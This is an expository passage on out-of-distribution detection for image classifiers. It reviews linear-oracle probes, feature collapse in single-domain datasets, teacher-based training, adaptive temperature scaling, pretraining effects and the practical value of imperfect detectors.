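In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, with dogs as OOD data. The network classified 95% of ID images correctly, but the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7% for detecting dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs. In a plot of the two leading principal components, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. In another experiment, a small convolutional network trained on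 cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

These tasks are tiny, and a two-dimensional plot can't rule out a difference in the other 510 directions. Training a linear classifier on the cat and dog features would be a better test. Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on ImageNet networks.

### An oracle that sees OOD examples

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features, then tested it on held-out features of both kinds. The OOD sets were Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. They call the classifier an oracle because a real detector has no examples of the OOD data, and they treat 1 minus its AUROC as an error that no feature score can avoid.

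On ImageNet-OOD, this error shrank very slowly as models grew. It was still over 5% for ViT-G/14, the largest model in DINOv2, a family of transformers trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images.

Actual scores did worse than the oracle, so the features held information that the scores did not use. To find out why, Li and colleagues applied PCA to the ID and OOD features together and computed the Mahalanobis distance from only the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, choosing the number that gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average across two ResNets and two vision transformers, and it closed almost the whole gap to the oracle on the transformers. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which use only ID data, brought little or no improvement on the transformers.

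The best components depended on the OOD data. On ViT-S/16, a smaller version of ViT-B/16, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist.

But part of the 10-point gain may not require OOD data. The leading components have the highest variance, so keeping them also removes the low-variance directions that the Mahalanobis distance magnifies. In a separate test on a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gave those directions less weight by blending the covariance matrix with the identity, and detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A comparison using the same number of components from ID features alone would show how much the OOD examples add. However, the right amount of blending also depends on the OOD data, since the low-variance directions were the useful ones for detecting house numbers in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment.

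Adding OOD examples to the training data has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards, porcupines and a third class meant to cover everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples. The third class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Ambiguous photographs and confident mistakes

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be uncertain about them even though they are ID. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and tested how well scores separated them from the images in ImageNet-OOD. Logit and probability scores had AUROCs of only about 60%.

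FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Across 14 models and three OOD sets, it averaged 66.5% for the largest softmax probability and was above 60% for the largest logit, entropy and energy.

Li and colleagues attribute these errors to low uncertainty on OOD images, which is only part of the explanation. An OOD image is accepted if it scores higher than the least certain 5% of ID images. Ambiguous ID images lower this threshold, so many accepted OOD images may have fairly uncertain predictions.

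Two of the other examples are weaker than they look. The scores were close to chance on the "striped" images in Textures, but some of these show zebras, an ImageNet class. The other example uses a language model that classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The scores accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from a dataset based on image captions, but that dataset uses the same three labels, so a user may want its pairs accepted. The scores also accepted 83% to 88% of the examples from a question-answering dataset, which is a clearer failure.

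### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

ImageNet and CIFAR contain many kinds of photographs, while a medical or satellite classifier may see only one kind of image. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026; not the group behind CORE) studied eight such "single-domain" datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images, food and rocks. They trained on about two thirds of the classes in each dataset, then tested OOD detection on the remaining classes and, separately, on images from other domains, such as digits, textures and chest X-rays.

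Some scores failed badly on images from other domains, which one would expect to be easy to detect. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, gives detailed results for a ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue. With the energy score, catching 95% of texture photographs meant rejecting 98.5% of the familiar tissue images, compared with 61.0% to catch 95% of the images of unseen tissue types. For the Mahalanobis distance, the figures were 13.2% and 40.8%.

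Yang and colleagues explain the failure with a linear model. Suppose an input is $x = ya + s$, where $y$ is 1 or −1 for the two classes, $a$ is the direction that separates them, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the class. The network computes features $h = Ax$, and training penalizes large weights. Responding to directions perpendicular to $a$ increases the penalty without improving the classification, so the best $A$ ignores them. For any shift $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$,

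$$A(x+\delta) = Ax$$

The shifted input has exactly the same features as the original, however different it looks, so no score computed from its features, logits or softmax probabilities can detect it.

To see whether real networks behave like this, Yang and colleagues measured the effective rank of the training features,

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \log q_j\Big)$$

where $q_j$ is the share of the variance in principal direction $j$. It is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and $d$ if it is spread evenly over all of them. For the ResNet-50 trained on six types of colon tissue, it was 5.2 out of a possible 2,048. On six of the eight datasets, it was close to the number of training classes.

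This shows that training features vary in few directions, but not that OOD features do too. The paper's theorems assume that both ID and OOD features have only small components outside the main class directions. In the paper's measurements, these components were larger for OOD features than for ID features in 38 of 40 comparisons. The features therefore retain some of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. This fits the much better results of the Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies such small deviations.

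Effective rank also doesn't predict which datasets are hardest. The rock dataset had an effective rank of 308 with only five training classes, which the theory treats as mild collapse. Yet in the earlier paper, using the Mahalanobis distance to catch 95% of images from other domains meant rejecting 44.2% of familiar rock images, compared with 12.5% of familiar colon tissue images. The rock classifier had only about 1,250 training images, fewer than it had features, so a poor covariance estimate may be part of the reason.

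### Learning from a teacher

Yang and colleagues' remedy changes the training so that the classifier keeps more of this information. It uses a small DINOv2 model as a fixed "teacher":

1. Compute the teacher's feature $u$ for each training image, the mean for each class and the overall mean $\mu_u$.
2. Remove the directions that separate the class means. If $P$ projects onto those directions, what remains is $v = (I-P)(u-\mu_u)$.
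3. Train the classifier as usual, but add a small network $g$ that predicts $v$ from the classifier's own feature $h$. The loss is
$$-\log p_y + 1 - \cos\big(g(h), v\big)$$
4. Discard the teacher and $g$ after training. Scoring an image then costs no more than before.

The second term rewards the classifier for keeping information it doesn't need to tell the classes apart. The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet-50, averaged over the eight datasets.

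| Score | Other domains: ordinary training | With teacher | Unseen classes: ordinary training | With teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 81.0 | 84.3 | 73.0 | 76.6 |
| Energy | 81.7 | 85.4 | 72.9 | 77.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.4 | 92.4 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| ViM | 90.8 | 95.3 | 73.7 | 78.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.2 | 95.6 | 72.4 | 77.6 |

Every score improved on both tests without any OOD examples. The scoring methods didn't change, so the gains must come from the features. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.2% on rocks but fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on yoga poses. When the classifier itself started as a DINOv2 model, the teacher helped less, and detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved only from 91.4% to 92.0% on other domains.

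The Mahalanobis distance computed directly from the teacher's features did far better on other domains, at 99.6%, but reached only 62.3% on unseen classes. The earlier paper therefore uses two networks in sequence. It first rejects images from other domains using a nearest-neighbour score on DINOv2 features, then applies a score on the classifier's features to the rest. Averaged over ten datasets, this raised the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC on other domains from 91.1% to 99.2% and lowered it only slightly on unseen classes, from 76.1% to 75.8%. The drawback is having to run a second network for every image.

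### Does the linear oracle set a limit?

Li and colleagues' oracle uses only a flat boundary, while many scores are nonlinear. In the worked example, S lies halfway between the two class means. If OOD features scatter around S the way training features scatter around their class means, every linear function of the features has an AUROC of 50%, because the OOD and training features are both symmetric around S. The Mahalanobis distance still separates the two groups almost perfectly. An oracle error of 5% therefore doesn't prove that other feature scores have the same error.

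In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, the best of six real scores consistently performed worse than the oracle, even though some of the six were nonlinear. The objection weakens the claim that the error is irreducible, but it doesn't show how to reduce it.

The oracle can also give overly optimistic results, because it may use differences unrelated to new classes. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) ran similar tests with networks trained on CIFAR-10. A linear classifier used the networks' features to separate CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly from images in STL-10, a dataset that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The classifier must have relied largely on differences in how the two datasets' images look.

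An oracle can do much better than real scores. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, Balachandran's linear classifier had an AUROC of 95.3%, while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores had 63.5%. The last feature clearly separated the two datasets, but these scores are based on ID data alone, which wasn't enough for them to isolate the direction that separates the two.

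Other failures come from the test itself. Balachandran examined a document classifier on a benchmark that counted memos as OOD, although both the classifier and the detector had memos in their training data. The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, and it rose to 91.1% after Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained both. A very low AUROC therefore does not prove that a class is undetectable.

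### Using earlier layers

The last feature can't contain more information about the image than the layers before it, so a score may recover something by looking further back. Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues, in *ATS*, proposed adaptive temperature scaling in 2024. It gives each image its own softmax temperature:

1. For each of $L$ layers, average the activations over all channels and positions, counting negative values as zero.
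2. Compare this average with those of the training images. If $F_\ell$ is the share of training images with an average no higher than the test image's, compute
$$p_\ell = 2\min(F_\ell,\, 1-F_\ell)$$
which is small if the average is unusually low or unusually high.
3. Combine the layers into a temperature, and divide all the logits by it before computing a score:
$$T = -2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log p_\ell$$

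With three layers and $p_\ell = 0.5$ in each, the temperature is 4.2. With $p_\ell = 0.01$, it is 27.6, so the logits shrink much more.

For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, this raised the average AUROC of the largest softmax probability from 77.1% to 92.3% over eight OOD sets. On handwritten digits, it rose from 75.0% to 98.8%. But on the Places scene photographs, all seven scores that Krumpl and colleagues tested got worse, and the AUROC of the energy score fell from 78.2% to 56.8%. Early layers worked best for house numbers, while later layers worked better for one set of scene photographs.

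On an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the AUROC of the largest softmax probability rose from 83.0% to 89.6%, but that of energy fell from 85.5% to 79.9%. The large-temperature limit probably explains the difference. For ID images, each layer adds about 2 to $T$ on average, so 20 layers give a temperature of around 40. The largest probability then ranks images by $(l_{\max}-\bar l)/T$. If the mean logit is near zero, this is almost the same as the largest logit divided by $T$, and the two scores' AUROCs do differ by only 0.01 points. Energy depends mainly on the variance of all 1,000 logits, and the largest logit contributes little to that variance.

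Earlier layers therefore help most with images that look very different from the training data. Their average activation is a crude summary that is unlikely to separate dogs from cats in photographs of the same style. More detailed summaries might, but a detector would again have to find the relevant differences without access to the OOD data.

### Pretraining on more classes

Pretraining on a wider range of images can lead the encoder to learn features that the final classes don't require. Li and colleagues recommend such pretraining, with reservations. They compared 54 ImageNet classifiers and found that the AUROC of the largest softmax probability rose almost linearly with accuracy, up to an accuracy of about 75%. Among more accurate models, the pretraining data mattered more.

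The largest improvement on ImageNet-OOD came from models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes the classes that ImageNet-OOD treats as new. Such pretraining helps if future OOD inputs resemble the pretraining data, but the improvement doesn't show that the models can detect inputs unlike anything they were trained on.

The medical results are more encouraging. Using nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features, Yang and colleagues could catch 95% of chest X-rays while rejecting only 0.1% of colon tissue images. They consider both kinds of image to be outside DINOv2's pretraining domain, so wide pretraining can help with new kinds of images as well as familiar ones.

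Fine-tuning can undo some of the benefit, though. When the Mahalanobis distance was used to detect images from other domains, its AUROC fell from 99.6% with the original DINOv2 features to 91.4% after fine-tuning on single-domain data. For unseen classes within the same domain, it rose from 62.3% to 72.7%.

### Useful but imperfect detection

A detector can be worth using even if it misses some OOD inputs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a score accepts 60% of these at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ID inputs. It then rejects 40 OOD inputs and 495 ID inputs. The score may be worth using if a person can check all 535 rejected inputs and missing an OOD input would have serious consequences, but probably not if each false alarm stops a production line.

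The value of those 495 rejections also depends on whether the classifier had labelled the images correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues for judging a monitor by how well it rejects incorrect predictions, whether or not the inputs are OOD. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* takes a similar position.

This is a good reason to keep using the scores, especially the largest softmax probability, which detects misclassifications well. But it changes the task instead of answering Li and colleagues' objection, and the most dangerous errors still go undetected. When a network confidently labels a dog as a truck, the prediction is wrong by either standard, and a score based on the network's confidence won't flag it.
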